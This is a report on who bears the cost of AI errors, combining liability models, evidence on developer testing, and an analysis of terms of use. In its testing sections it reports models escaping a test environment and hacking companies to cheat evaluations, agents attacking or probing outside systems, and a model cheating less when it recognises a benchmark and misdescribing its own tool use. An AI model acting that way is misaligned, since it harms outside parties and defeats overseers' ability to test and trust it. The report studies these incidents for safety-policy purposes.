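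The developer has some reason to invest even though accidents cost it nothing, because a safer model saves the agencies money and the developer can charge them for that. But it negotiates the fee after it has paid for the safety work, and it gets only part of the saving in the negotiation.

In a simplified version with invented numbers, ten agencies each want 8 units of safety work behind their chatbot. If the developer does *n* units, they replace √*n* units of each agency's own work. Every unit costs 1, and the developer's fee gives it half of what its work saves the agencies. The total cost is lowest, at 55, when the developer does 25 units, which replace 5 of each agency's units and leave it 3 to do. But the developer stops at 6.25 units, because another unit would save the agencies 2 between them and earn the developer only 1, the same as its cost. The developer's work then replaces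 only 2.5 of each agency's units, so each agency does 5.5 and the total cost is 61.25.

The agencies would benefit from jointly paying the developer for more work. But each agency bargains alone, and one that paid extra would mostly help its rivals.

In this example the chatbots end up equally safe under both plans, because the agencies make up for what the developer leaves out. The loss is that ten companies do work that one could have done more cheaply. If the developer does so much that the agencies add nothing, nobody makes up for its under-investment, which can make every chatbot less safe.

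Competition, by contrast, pushes the agencies to do more safety work. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals. It counts all of this as a gain, though much of it is a loss to the other agencies. With ten agencies whose services are fairly similar (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), Tsoy's formulas imply that each agency values a cut in its own accident costs four times as highly as the industry as a whole does. The agencies therefore do more safety work than would maximise the industry's total profit.

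That doesn't mean they do too much, because industry profit leaves out the harm to travellers that the companies don't pay for. Tsoy's main measure of welfare leaves it out too, since it counts what consumers gain from their purchases but not the harm they suffer from accidents. More competition can reduce safety, because as the number of agencies grows, each has fewer sales to protect and aims for a lower level of safety.

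Tsoy's model differs greatly from the race between developers because it contains no delay. It also assumes that accidents always cost the agency money, which may not be true if misled travellers rarely complain.

### What happens when the law moves liability from one company to the other

Suppose an agency's chatbot causes accidents that cost the agency $100,000 a year, and a new law makes the developer pay $60,000 of that. In Tsoy's model, the developer raises its fee by $60,000, which the agency can afford because the law saves it the same amount. Both companies earn the same profits and do as much safety work as before, although one might expect the developer to become more careful and the agency less so.

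The outcome is different if travellers had been bearing the $60,000, because making the developer pay then adds a cost that neither company had before. The developer can pass this on in its fee too, but the two companies together have more to gain from preventing accidents. However, the extra cost also makes the chatbot less profitable, which reduces what the companies will spend on it. Tsoy finds that the incentive to prevent accidents is the stronger effect if safety work can remove most of the new cost.

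Whether the companies pay for accidents may matter more for safety than which of them pays. That may not hold for every contract, because Tsoy assumes that the negotiation over the fee also settles how much safety work the agency will do. If the developer can't observe that work, an agency that no longer pays for accidents may become careless.

### Why a weak floor backfires in one model and not in the other

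In Tsoy's model, which assumes perfect enforcement, a safety floor never makes the final product less safe. A floor for chatbots has no effect unless it is above what the agencies already choose, in which case the agencies do more and the developer does no less. A floor for the developer's model may lead the agencies to do less, but never by enough to reduce total safety. However, a very strict floor may lead agencies to stop using the developer's model or the developer to leave the market.

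Tsoy says the disagreement arises because Laufer and colleagues use a simple cost function and don't model competition and bargaining directly.

One difference between the models is how the deployer responds when the developer does less. In the model of Laufer and colleagues, an unregulated deployer adds 0.25 whatever the developer has done, so any gap the developer leaves stays open. A regulatory floor forces the deployer to fill the gap, which gives the developer a reason to leave one. In Tsoy's model, the agencies aim for a fixed total and fill the gap even without a floor, so a weak floor gives the developer no new opportunity to do less.

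The other difference is when the companies agree on payment. In Laufer and colleagues' model, they fix their shares of the revenue before the developer invests, so a developer that does nothing still keeps its full share. In Tsoy's model, they settle the fee afterwards, and a developer that has left more work to the agencies gets a lower fee.

Real contracts probably include both kinds. A deployer that tests a finished model and then negotiates a price is closer to Tsoy's agencies. A deployer that signs a long contract and receives new versions of the model is closer to the one in the other theoretical model. A weak rule aimed only at deployers would be riskier in that second case.

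Tsoy's reassuring result also applies only to fairly minor errors that become steadily rarer as companies add safety data, not to catastrophic risks. It assumes that no agency gains enough from AI to drive the others out of business.

### From safety investment to testing

Both models allow the deployer's safety work to replace the developer's, as it can for some tests. Either company can measure how often an AI model contradicts a document it has been given, so either may be tempted to leave this to the other. But other tests go undone if one company skips them, because the other can't run them. Only the agency, for example, can test the chatbot against its own refund rule.

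Testing also differs from safety training in how its benefits spread. When a developer trains its model to make fewer mistakes, every agency gets a better model, even if it never hears about the training. A test benefits the agencies only if the developer fixes the faults it finds or reports them to the agencies. Otherwise, ten agencies may each pay to rediscover the same fault, and each may have to settle for a clumsier repair than retraining the model.

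The main lesson about free-riding also applies here. A developer has less reason to run a test if it expects its customers to run the same one, and a legal duty on those customers can strengthen that expectation.

### When the operator should pay

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) comes closer to testing because its model includes an operator who can check the AI system's answers. The operator is a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, who both deploys and uses the system. A hallucination is an answer that is stated confidently but has no sound basis.

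The developer first chooses its system's accuracy, meaning the chance that a recommendation has a sound basis, and sets a price. Nobody else can observe the accuracy. The operator then decides whether to buy the system. Once bought, the system recommends either a safe option, such as an established drug, or a risky one, such as surgery. The risky option benefits the operator but sometimes harms a third party. The operator can pay to check the recommendation before choosing. A recommendation without a sound basis is effectively a coin toss, and a check will often, but not always, reveal this.

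If the operator is liable for the harm, it checks exactly when doing so benefits society overall. But the developer does nothing to improve accuracy, because it pays nothing when someone is hurt and can't charge more for an improvement that buyers can't see. If the developer is liable for harm caused by following its system's advice, it invests in accuracy, but the operator has less reason to check, though it may still do so to protect its reputation.

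De Chiara and colleagues give one set of numbers for comparing the two rules. The risky option brings the operator a gain of 4. It has a 30% chance of being the wrong choice, in which case it does 20 of harm to a third party and the operator loses 4 in reputation. A check costs 0.2 and catches 80% of hallucinations. With these numbers, the operator checks favourable recommendations only if it is liable and the system is not very accurate. In the table, the net benefit is the operator and developer's combined gain minus all the harm.

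| Accuracy before the developer invests | Who is liable | Accuracy after investment | Does the operator check? | Chance of harm | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Operator | 0.50 | Yes | 1.5% | 1.12 |
| 0.5 | Developer | 0.63 | No | 5.5% | 0.99 |
| 0.8 | Operator | 0.80 | Yes | 0.6% | 2.04 |
| 0.8 | Developer | 0.89 | No | 1.6% | 2.19 |
| 0.9 | Operator | 0.90 | No | 1.5% | 2.36 |
| 0.9 | Developer | 0.98 | No | 0.3% | 2.60 |

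If the system's starting accuracy is 0.5, the operator's checks are worth more than the developer's improvements, so the operator should be liable. At 0.9, the operator wouldn't check under either rule, but developer liability still produces a more accurate system, so the developer should be liable. This is why De Chiara and colleagues conclude that operator liability can be the better rule only if it leads the operator to check. With these numbers, the better rule changes at a starting accuracy of about 0.65, so a law that suits today's systems might not suit later ones.

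In the middle case, at 0.8, developer liability has the higher net benefit even though it leads to more than twice as much harm, because the operator saves the cost of checking and misses fewer opportunities to choose the risky option when it would have been right. This comparison assumes that money fully compensates the victims. Anyone who doubts that would want to keep the operator liable for longer.

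In the model, a liable developer can also free-ride on an operator that checks for hallucinations to protect its reputation. If those checks catch 80% of hallucinations, the developer has only a fifth as much reason to prevent them. Better checking can therefore lead to a less accurate system, and accuracy sometimes falls further than is efficient.

One possible compromise is to hold the developer liable if the operator checked, and the operator liable otherwise. This encourages checking and gives the developer some reason to invest. But operators may then check only to escape liability, and a court would have to establish whether a check took place and sometimes what it found. Once a system is so accurate that operators stop checking, the developer escapes liability and stops investing. If the two split the damages instead, every share moved to the operator weakens the developer's reason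 to improve the system.

De Chiara and colleagues find that developer liability is always better than operator liability for activities that would be worth the risk even without AI advice. All of these results assume that there is a single developer and that both parties can pay for any harm they cause.

### What depends on whether the companies can see each other's work

Tsoy finds that dividing existing liability differently between the companies changes only the fee, while De Chiara and colleagues find that the division can determine whether anyone checks or invests. The results are compatible because the companies in the two models can observe different things. In Tsoy's model, the agencies know how much safety work the developer has done, and when the developer is liable, the fee negotiation also covers the agencies' work. The companies can therefore agree on a fee that offsets how the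 law divides liability. In De Chiara and colleagues' model, the operator can't see the developer's investment, so it can't pay for it.

De Chiara and colleagues confirm this by changing their assumption so that buyers can observe accuracy. Operator liability alone then leads to the right amount of both investment and checking. Besides revealing faults, a public test that buyers trust could therefore give the developer a reason to improve its system even where the law makes somebody else pay.

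Together, the models suggest that a rule aimed at one company should account for how the other will respond. If the companies can observe and enforce each other's safety work, the law can leave much of the division of responsibility to them, as long as they jointly bear the cost of the harm. If they can't, it is risky to relieve one of them of all responsibility or to place a weak duty on the deployer alone.

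All three papers are theoretical, and none measures what real companies do. To find out whether weak rules backfire, researchers would need records of developers' testing from before and after a law that bound only their customers. They could check whether liability is passed through in developers' fees, though fees also change for many other reasons. The prediction about checking would be easier to test. Researchers could give professionals the same AI tool, tell half of them that the developer would pay for any mistakes, and count how often each group checked the tool's answers.

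## How much testing do developers and deployers actually do?

Most of the public evidence on how much companies actually test comes from two developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, and from journalists who cover them. It includes a lot of detail about which tests the developers ran, but much less about the hours, people and money that went into them.

### Testing time at OpenAI in 2025

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time it gave its safety testers. According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, testers had six months with GPT-4 in 2023 but now had days, sometimes less than a week. The *Financial Times* cited eight people familiar with the matter and also described fewer resources and less thorough testing, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing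 as it races to innovate* (2025) links the cut to competition, which would fit the racing developer in the accident model.

This is fairly good evidence that deadlines shrank, because testers know their own deadlines. It is weaker evidence about total effort, because larger teams and automation can partly make up for lost time. Five people working for 26 weeks put in 130 person-weeks, a hundred people working for one week put in 100, and software can run thousands of test prompts overnight. But some faults appear only after long use, and extra testers can't make up for the lack of long use in a few days.

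A company can also change which harms it tests for. Five days after the newspaper's report, Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. Such a change could reduce testing for one kind of harm without shortening any deadline.

### What the 2026 system cards contain

A system card is a safety report that a developer publishes with a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview runs to more than 240 pages. About 90 pages cover alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developer intends. Six cover honesty and invented facts, the subject closest to the travel agency's problem. Tests of ordinary conversation are in an appendix because Anthropic gave the model only to a limited set of partners.

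OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published on 3 September 2026, covers harmful requests, teenage users and attempts to get around the model's safety training, among other subjects. OpenAI also ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff. Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

These companies do a good deal of testing, but a business customer would struggle to estimate harm from the results. OpenAI built its main set of conversation tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates don't represent average use. It also runs these tests without the safeguards that surround the model in a product. The scores are good for comparing models. For example, OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks hidden in material such as web pages, up from 96.23%, so about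 one-eighteenth as many attacks succeeded. The harm from the remaining 0.21% would depend on how many attackers try and what the model can reach, which vary by deployer.

The cards also contain mistakes, and a long card doesn't guarantee careful work. OpenAI revised Astra's scores on a health benchmark nineteen days after release because it had misconfigured the test. Anthropic corrected its description of a grading change in the card for two later models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. It hadn't yet made that change when it ran the published tests. Publishing corrections is better than hiding them, but a customer who used a score before it was corrected would have relied on a wrong number.

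### Testing before staff use a model

A developer's own staff are usually the first to use a new model. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton calculated from a chart by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's internal models were on average more capable than its public ones from late February to late September 2026. A test done before public release may therefore follow months of internal use in which the model had access to company systems.

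Anthropic reviewed an early version of Mythos Preview for 24 hours before making it widely available to staff on 24 February. This was its first such review, and it was meant to check that the model wouldn't damage internal systems. In the system card, published six weeks later, Anthropic writes that using the model internally exposed some problems in its safety processes.

Automated tests can check a lot in 24 hours, but they can't show how a model behaves over a week-long task. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests a legal minimum that starts at ten days and might rise to 90, partly because more capable models may have problems that take longer to surface.

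*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model that could work alone for very long periods. During limited use by staff, the model failed in ways that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had not captured. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures, improved the model and its monitoring, and restored limited access. It had seen no serious repeat of the failures when it published the account in July, several weeks after restoring access.

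OpenAI went further for Astra, restricting access at first and requiring the model to pass alignment tests before wider internal use. It is hard to know how common such checks are. Alan Chan of GovAI, a think tank, told reporters in September that models inside the labs "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). Chan suggested that this may have contributed to recent incidents but did not cite a specific one.

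### Delays and pauses in 2026

Some of those incidents happened during testing. Gioino reports that OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Anthropic's models hacked three companies during its own tests. Both developers were running the models without safeguards that they use on public versions. Testing can therefore create its own externality, because the hacked companies had no say in how securely the developers ran the tests.

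In response, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026). It used the time to harden its research systems and extend its monitoring. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a critical level of hacking ability in Astra. It later concluded that Astra had reached that level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened and tested its protections. It restarted the large training run on 28 August but kept holding back some smaller ones, and it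 released Astra on 3 September. Later that month, it paused training again after its agents probed government websites in unexpected ways, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

Anthropic decided against a general release of Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking abilities, although it says its safety policy didn't require this. In June it released a later model in two forms, one for general use with extra safeguards and one for a small number of trusted partners. An Anthropic manager called that release "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

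These decisions are evidence against the simplest version of the race argument, in which no company ever waits. OpenAI writes that the new security standards brought "great cost and delays" to its research. But it began the pauses only after an incident or a worrying result, and they lasted weeks rather than months. All of these delays concerned hacking or models that exceeded their permissions, so they provide little evidence of how hard a company looks for ordinary errors, such as a misstated refund rule.

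A developer can also delay a release without spending all of the added time on testing. Astra came out 27 days after the August announcement, and much of the work in that period went into isolating computers and building safeguards. Axios reported that, according to OpenAI's technical staff, the company was slowing its testing while it upgraded security. OpenAI gave safety and alignment work priority when it moved projects to the new systems, which suggests that it saw the problem.

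### What the work costs

In its August account, OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models, though this varies a lot between tasks. At that rate, monitoring training and evaluation tasks that used $10m of such computing would cost about $2m.

That is a large overhead, but much of it pays for a safeguard rather than for testing, because the monitoring system alerts staff, who must pause the activity if they can't rule out a serious violation within 30 minutes. The figure also excludes the salaries of the people who design tests and read the results. It can't be compared with the £5,000 the travel agency spends on a round of questions, or with the developer's $1m units of testing, because those pay for information before release.

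### Why a large budget can buy little information

A test is worth its cost only if it has a good enough chance of exposing a fault. In the earlier example, the travel agency's £5,000 round of testing was worth £7,800 because it would almost certainly reveal a misstated refund rule if there was one. Suppose the chatbot behaves differently under test, so that the round reveals the fault only half the time. The round is then worth £3,900, less than it costs, and the agency would be right not to buy it, even though its customers face the same risk as before. The agency would do better to look for a more realistic test.

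*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) measured how easily a model can recognise a test. OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 records of conversations and tasks and asked whether each came from an evaluation or from real use. The model labelled traditional evaluations, such as standard programming benchmarks, as evaluations almost 100% of the time, but gave that label to only 5.4% of real conversations. OpenAI notes that many of its own tests come from real conversations and so avoid being recognised this easily.

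Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment that gave two Anthropic models a task with a tempting way to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. But if the result holds up, a developer that tested Fable 5.2 only with the extra line would underestimate its cheating about fivefold.

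Tests can also understate how safely a model behaves in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar real situations, where an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle during a long task. All six did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often misjudged the test's purpose. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the true purpose or a false one shifted its score substantially, in opposite directions. This may explain why the extra line affected Fable 5.2, since that line revealed what the benchmark measured as well as that it was a test.

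A test can make a model look worse than it is, which can waste money on repairs, or better than it is, which leaves harm in place. Developers can't simply assume one or the other and adjust the scores. The problem isn't limited to US models. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that within a few months in 2026, Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to recognising them nearly as often as US models.

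### A test made from real conversations

OpenAI responded to the recognition problem by replaying real conversations. It takes recent conversations with an older model, removes that model's last answer and has the new model write a replacement. It then counts how often each kind of bad behaviour occurs in the new answers. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of these replays as evaluations, almost the same share as for real conversations.

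The company checked the method on about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Before GPT-5.4's release, the company recorded its predictions for 20 kinds of bad behaviour, and it later compared them with what happened. Across the models it studied, the typical prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, the method might have predicted 15 or about 7. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger. Most of those came from imperfect replays rather than users changing what they asked.

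Where rates changed a lot after release, the replays predicted the change better than the difficult prompts that OpenAI uses for its system cards. The replays would also have revealed a fault that nobody had thought to test for, in which the model used a web browser as a calculator and presented this as a search. OpenAI found no other new kind of misaligned behaviour in the conversations it examined. The browser fault is a strong argument for realistic tests, because they can reveal problems that are not on any list of known dangers.

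The method misses rare faults, though. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a product that handled 100 million messages a day would produce 500 failures daily. A fault that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Developers still need adversarial testers for rare and severe harms, and they can't easily check the predicted rates of those harms against what happens later.

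### When the tested system changes

A test result can also go out of date. On 29 September, less than four weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI updated the model's system card with a section on "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model. An always-on agent can fail in ways that a chatbot can't, so test results for the model may not apply to the new product.

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends that developers specify the exact version of the system, describe where and how people will use it, and state which later changes would invalidate the argument. It also recommends that they explain why they expect test results to hold in real use.

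For a deployer, keeping results current can cost more than the first test. Suppose the developer updates the travel agency's model every month. Repeating the £5,000 round each time would cost £60,000 a year, twice the £30,000 of harm that the refund error would cause. The agency could reuse its questions and have software mark the answers, which might make each repeat cheap enough to be worthwhile. If it tests only at launch, its results will be out of date by the end of the year because the model will have changed.

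### What deployers do

The best-documented tests by deployers come from developers that use their own models and are therefore deployers too. Before OpenAI's staff began using GPT-5.5 as a coding agent, the company used the new model to replay 120,000 of their sessions with GPT-5.4. Letting GPT-5.5 act on live systems would have been dangerous, so another model simulated the files, websites and tools. When the simulator had enough background material, a model could hardly distinguish the simulated sessions from real ones. The replays indicated that GPT-5.5 was more misaligned than its predecessor in most categories. OpenAI could test the model in its own setting this way because it had the records, the staff and full access to the model.

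An ordinary business could do something similar on a smaller scale by saving real questions and testing each new version on them. Its own questions would probably be more useful than questions from elsewhere. When OpenAI tried to predict its models' behaviour from WildChat, a public collection of conversations, its average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when it used its own recent data. The public data was still informative, so a new business with no records could start with that.

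OpenAI points out that the most informative evidence on a model is often available only to its developer, because real conversations are private. For the travel chatbot, the agency may hold that evidence instead, so even a thorough system card can't replace the agency's own test.

None of this shows how many ordinary businesses test a purchased system on their own cases. Travel agencies don't usually publish system cards for their chatbots, so their tests leave few public traces. Surveys can help, but the wording matters. An agency that tried five questions on launch day and one that ran five hundred could both truthfully say they test their AI. A useful survey would record how many of its own cases each business used, on which version, and whether it changed or cancelled anything as a result. It would also need to include small businesses and those that dropped a system after a bad result,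 since a sample of satisfied customers would miss both.

### Low disclosure, low effort or too little investment?

A company may publish little about its testing, do little testing, or do less testing than would be worthwhile for society. People often mistake evidence of one of these for evidence of another.

OpenAI and Anthropic disclose a lot about their testing methods and results, but test scores and report lengths don't show how much time or money went into the testing. The 2025 reports support the claim that OpenAI's testing deadlines became much shorter. The 2026 documents show testing at more stages, including before internal use, and a willingness to hold back valuable work. I would not infer from this that effort is high across the industry, because two companies that publish long safety reports may well be unusual.

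Under-investment is harder to establish. The nearest thing to direct evidence comes from the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI later used the hardest tasks from the evaluation its agents had been running to test whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its work. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. At a rate of 56%, five independent runs would have had about a 98% chance of exposing the behaviour. Running such a test beforehand would have cost far less than a break-in at another company.

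But OpenAI designed that test after the incident, when it knew what to look for, and the hard part may have been thinking of the test. OpenAI also believes that the production safeguards it had at the time would have prevented the break-in. That points to too little spending on safe test environments as much as to too little testing.

Better data could help distinguish between the three possibilities. To tell low disclosure from low effort, an inspector would need internal records of when each test began and ended, which version it covered, who worked on it and how much computing it used. If those records showed months of unpublished work, the problem would be low disclosure.

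Two teams could estimate how many faults further testing would find by testing the same model separately and comparing their lists. If one team finds 20 faults, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10, or 30. The teams have found 25 between them, so about five remain. This assumes that the teams work independently and that all faults are equally easy to find. Both teams are more likely to miss the hard ones, so the true number is probably higher.

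A more direct method would be to choose some releases at random and pay for one more round of testing on each. Suppose a round costs $1m, and one round in ten finds a fault that costs $2m to repair and would have caused $20m of harm. After repair costs, the average round is worth $1.8m, which is more than it costs, so the developers stopped too early. If only one round in fifty finds such a fault, the average round is worth $0.36m, and they were right to stop.

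## How do contracts and terms of use move risk onto customers and users?

Testing cannot prevent all harm, and contracts often determine who pays for the rest before it happens. Someone who opens a chatbot account accepts the provider's terms of use, and a business that buys access to a model accepts a commercial agreement. The provider is the company that offers the service, which may be a developer or a deployer. Most of these documents shift losses from the provider to the customer or user.

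### What each clause does

Suppose the travel agency had put every common clause into its chatbot's terms before the traveller lost her £900.

A warranty is a promise about a product's quality, and some warranties apply by law even if the seller never mentions them. A warranty disclaimer withdraws these promises, so the traveller can't argue that the agency owed her accurate answers. A negligence waiver also takes away her right to sue the agency for carelessness.

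If she still has a claim, other clauses can limit how much she recovers. An exclusion of damages rules out certain kinds of loss, usually "indirect" or "consequential" ones such as lost profits. If the mix-up also cost her a week's paid work, she probably couldn't recover those wages. A liability cap limits the total, so with a cap of £100 she would lose at least £800 even if she won.

A user indemnity makes the user pay when somebody else sues the provider. For example, if a user published a travel guide that an agency's chatbot had written, and a publisher sued the agency because the text copied one of its books, the agency could require the user to cover the costs.

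Use restrictions list what users may not do with the system. They can prevent harm by forbidding uses the provider hasn't tested. But a user who breaks a restriction may lose her account and any protection the provider had promised, and may have to indemnify the provider.

An arbitration clause sends disputes to a private decision-maker instead of a court, and a class waiver stops users from suing as a group. Neither changes what the provider legally owes, but few people will pursue a £900 claim alone.

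### The terms of 86 products

In *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, Newman and Sawicki (2026) counted these clauses in the terms of 86 generative AI products. They drew the products from a venture-capital firm's list of the 50 most visited AI websites and a law firm's list of products its clients wanted to follow, leaving out cloud services and products that rely on private contracts with businesses. Research assistants collected the terms between January and May 2025. At least two of them coded each set by hand, and Newman and Sawicki, both law professors, settled any disagreements.

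| Clause | Share of the 86 products |
|---|---|
| Excludes or limits warranties | 97.7% |
| Excludes some kinds of damages | 96.5% |
| Allows changes to the terms without the other side's consent | 96.5% |
| Makes the user indemnify the provider | 87.2% (75 products) |
| Purports to void negligence claims | 84.9% |
| Caps or fixes damages | 83.7% |
| Requires arbitration | 54.7% |
| Waives class actions | 51.2% |

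The caps on damages are low. Of the 72 products with a cap, 24 limit damages to whatever the user has paid, which is nothing for a free account. Another seven set a fixed sum between $50 and $500. The other 41 combine the two methods. Adobe Firefly's terms, for example, cap damages at $100 or three months' fees, whichever is greater.

Some of the results are better for users. Arbitration clauses are less common than in an earlier study of online terms in other industries, which found them in 66% of cases. Of the 47 AI products with an arbitration clause, 31 let users go to a small-claims court. Only one product expressly requires the user to pay the costs of a dispute.

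The percentages are shares of products, and ChatGPT counts the same as an obscure image editor, so the share of users who have accepted each clause could be quite different. The terms are also more than eighteen months old, and nearly all of these providers can change them at will.

### An indemnity for copying that the user can't see

Newman and Sawicki worry most about copyright. A model may produce text or images that closely resemble a protected work, and the user may not know the work exists. Of the 75 products whose terms require users to indemnify the provider, only ten name AI output as a trigger, but 60 apply the indemnity to any use of the service and 64 to any breach of the terms. Of the 72 products whose terms require promises from users, half require a promise not to infringe anyone's rights while using the service. Only two products, Adobe Firefly and SummarizeBot, come with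 a promise to indemnify the user for copyright claims over output.

US courts can award up to $30,000 for each infringed work, even when the infringement was innocent. If a copyright owner won $300,000 from a provider over ten outputs, the provider could demand the full amount from the user who prompted them.

A company seems unlikely to bankrupt its own customers, and Newman and Sawicki accept that doing so would usually be bad for business. They reply that the American recording industry sued people who shared music online, one of whom faced a $1.92m verdict over 24 songs. That comparison is fairly weak, because those people were not paying the record companies for the service they used. Their better reply is that a provider bankrupted by copyright lawsuits would have no customers left to protect, and the trustee who collected its assets might have a duty to pursue its former users. Newman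 and Sawicki cite no case of this happening to users of an AI product.

### Responsible for outputs, without control over them

Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Terms of (Ab)Use*, looked more closely at fewer services, from the position of a consumer in the EU. On 6 November 2025 they archived the 21 documents that made up the terms of Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Copilot, Mistral's Le Chat and ChatGPT. Two annotators read each service's terms and answered 59 questions about them. Paired annotators gave conflicting answers in 29 cases, and in another 57 only one had recorded the information. An annotator with experience of legal terms then went through these cases with each pair until they agreed.

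All six services make the user solely responsible for checking that inputs and outputs comply with the provider's rules. None accepts liability for outputs, promises any level of accuracy, or explains how a user could keep outputs within the rules. All six let the provider suspend or close the account of a user who breaks the rules.

Pandit and colleagues argue that users can't carry out this duty. An output depends on the model, hidden instructions that the provider adds to each request, and what the user typed. The user controls only the last. If an output breaks a rule, the user can try rephrasing the request, but often nobody can tell whether the request or the model was at fault.

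This argument works well for a false statement or an accidental copy, but less well for deliberate misuse. Pandit and colleagues mention that X held users solely responsible when its Grok model produced sexual images of children. Someone who asks for such an image knows what they are doing, but the company could also have blocked it. Since both could have prevented the harm, it is wrong for a clause to make only one of them responsible for preventing it, whoever ends up paying.

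Users also control what they do with an output, even if they can't control how the model produces it. They can decide not to publish an answer, or not to cancel a holiday because of it. That choice is useful only to the extent that they can tell a good answer from a bad one.

### What business customers agree to

Developers offer businesses somewhat better terms. The table compares Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* as of November 2026 with the services agreement OpenAI published in May 2025.

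| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Promise about quality | The service will largely match its documentation | None; the service comes "as is" |
| Who must evaluate the outputs | The customer | The customer, who must also warn its users to check facts |
| What the developer indemnifies | Intellectual-property claims | Intellectual-property claims |
| What the customer indemnifies | Claims related to its application or content, or to use that breaks the agreement | Claims related to inputs and other data it provides, or to use that breaks certain rules |
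| Liability cap, for either side | Payments over the previous 12 months | Fees over the previous 12 months |
| What the cap doesn't cover | Indemnities, gross negligence, wilful misconduct and payments due | Indemnities |

OpenAI has since replaced this agreement. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to online terms, dates the new version to 1 January 2026. According to its machine-written summary, *OpenAI Business Terms*, customers still have to arbitrate disputes and can recover at most twelve months' payments.

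OpenAI and Anthropic protect business customers against copyright claims that most consumers have to face alone. Mondaq's *Anthropic Joins the Party Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers* reports that IBM and Google were offering similar protection around the start of 2024, though generally not for free versions. But under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), the indemnity for outputs doesn't apply if the customer modified the output or combined it with somebody else's products. Read literally, that could exclude many deployers, since most of them build the output into a product. Anthropic's similar exception applies only "to the extent" that the claim arises from the combination.

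Neither developer promises to compensate a business whose chatbot misleads a customer. The indemnity that the business gives the developer may even require the business to pay the developer. If the traveller's friend, who has no contract with anyone, sued OpenAI over the refund advice, the May 2025 agreement would require the agency to cover OpenAI's losses, because the claim relates to the agency's application. No cap would apply. Anthropic's indemnity looks narrower. It doesn't clearly cover a claim over a wrong answer to a permitted question, though a lawyer might argue that the claim relates to the traveller's question, which counts as an input.

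These agreements at least make clear who has to test for what. An agency that reads them can't assume that the developer has checked the chatbot against the agency's refund rule. The agreements are less helpful with faults in the model itself. OpenAI promised customers an independent auditor's report on request, but the audit covered security, not how often the model makes things up.

Developers have extended the same approach to agents. OpenAI's current service terms make users responsible for whatever its always-on agents do on their behalf, including purchases, and for supervising those agents in proportion to the possible consequences. ConductAtlas recorded this clause on 30 September 2026, a day after OpenAI added the agents to Astra's system card. For businesses that want to list products with OpenAI, the *Merchant Feed Terms of Service* set a harsher limit, capping OpenAI's total liability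 at $1,000.

Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* reports that 88% of AI vendors cap their liability, compared with 81% of ordinary online software vendors, using data from TermScout, a company that certifies contracts. People often quote these figures for the whole market, but Mack describes the AI contracts only as "a sampling" and gives neither their number nor their dates. If there were 50 of them, the true share could plausibly lie anywhere from 76% to 94%, so the 88% figure can't show that AI vendors differ from other software vendors.

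### A $2m loss and three contracts

To see how these clauses combine, suppose a travel company buys a chatbot from a software firm, which built it on a developer's model. The chatbot misstates the refund rule, and 2,500 travellers lose $800 each, $2m in total. The travel company's terms cap damages at $100 per traveller. Damages are capped at a year's fees in both its contract with the software firm ($300,000) and the software firm's contract with the developer ($60,000). Suppose also that each seller has broken its contract, so that only the other clauses matter.

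| What happens | Travellers lose | Travel company loses | Software firm loses | Developer loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three caps hold | $1.75m | $0 | $190,000 | $60,000 |
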